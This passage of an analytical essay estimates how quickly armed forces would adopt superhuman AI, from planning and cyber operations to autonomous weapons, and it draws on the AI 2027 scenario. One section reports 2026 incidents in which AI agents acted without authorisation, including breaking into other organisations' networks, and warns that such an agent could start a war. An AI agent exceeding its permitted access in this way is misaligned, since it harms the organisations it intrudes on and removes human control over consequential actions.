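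Replacing equipment takes longest. A navy that replaces 3% of its ships a year needs about 17 years to replace half of them. A superintelligence would therefore probably start by improving the weapons already in service. Horowitz similarly distinguishes on ChinaTalk between "trucks", the vehicles that carry a weapon, and "brains", the software that guides it. He thinks the brain sometimes matters much more than the truck.

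### Trust after the incidents of 2026

During 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their agents did things nobody had authorised, including breaking into other organisations' computers. There is little public sign so far that commanders trust such agents less as a result, though it would be reasonable if they did. Use of GenAI.mil kept growing over the summer. In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer, quoted by Graham, responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

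That is weak evidence about command, because people can use a chatbot to write reports without trusting it to launch weapons. The incidents seem most likely to slow the change from AI that recommends attacks to AI that carries them out, because an agent that ignores its limits could start a war if it is connected to missiles, a much greater harm than embarrassing the company that tested it.

When an AI agent breaks into a real network without permission, it also demonstrates an ability that military cyber units want. These units may be willing to use the agent on a separate system and accept some risk. Such incidents could therefore lead AI to spread quickly in offensive hacking while making it harder to get approval for AI in command.

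### How long adoption would probably take

People who expect AI to affect war quickly can reasonably say that software for planning, intelligence and hacking avoids most of the delay. The Pentagon's two million users support this, and a hacking team can be small enough to learn a new system in days. But the closer software gets to controlling something that must not fail, the more its adoption resembles that of a weapon. The Air Force worked on a new control system for GPS satellites for over 13 years and spent more than $7 billion before its own acquisition chief recommended cancelling it.

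These are rough estimates for a government that gets superhuman AI and is worried about a rival:

| Use of AI | Likely delay in peacetime | Likely delay in a major war |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and intelligence analysis | 2–8 months | Weeks to months |
| Cyber operations by specialist units | 1–6 months | Weeks |
| Better software for existing weapons | 1–3 years | 1–12 months |
| Attacks without human approval | 2–5 years | Months to 2 years |
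| New small drones in trained units | 1–3 years | 6–18 months |
| New complex weapons, such as submarine hunters or interceptors | 3–6 years | 2–4 years |

The estimates for new weapons include design, first production and testing, so they overlap with the time needed to build factories. They cover only the first useful units, and equipping a whole army would take longer. How soon armed forces would allow attacks without human approval also depends on where they are fighting. Horowitz expects them to use autonomous weapons in cities last, because recognising a warship at sea is much easier than telling a soldier from a civilian in a crowded street.

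On these estimates, *AI 2027* reasonably has generals relying on Agent-5's advice by mid-2028, six months after superintelligence. Removing humans from military decisions that soon would be very fast for a country at peace. Swarms of small drones are plausible in 2029, but that year seems at least a year too early for new interceptors for intercontinental missiles, even if superintelligence arrives on time.
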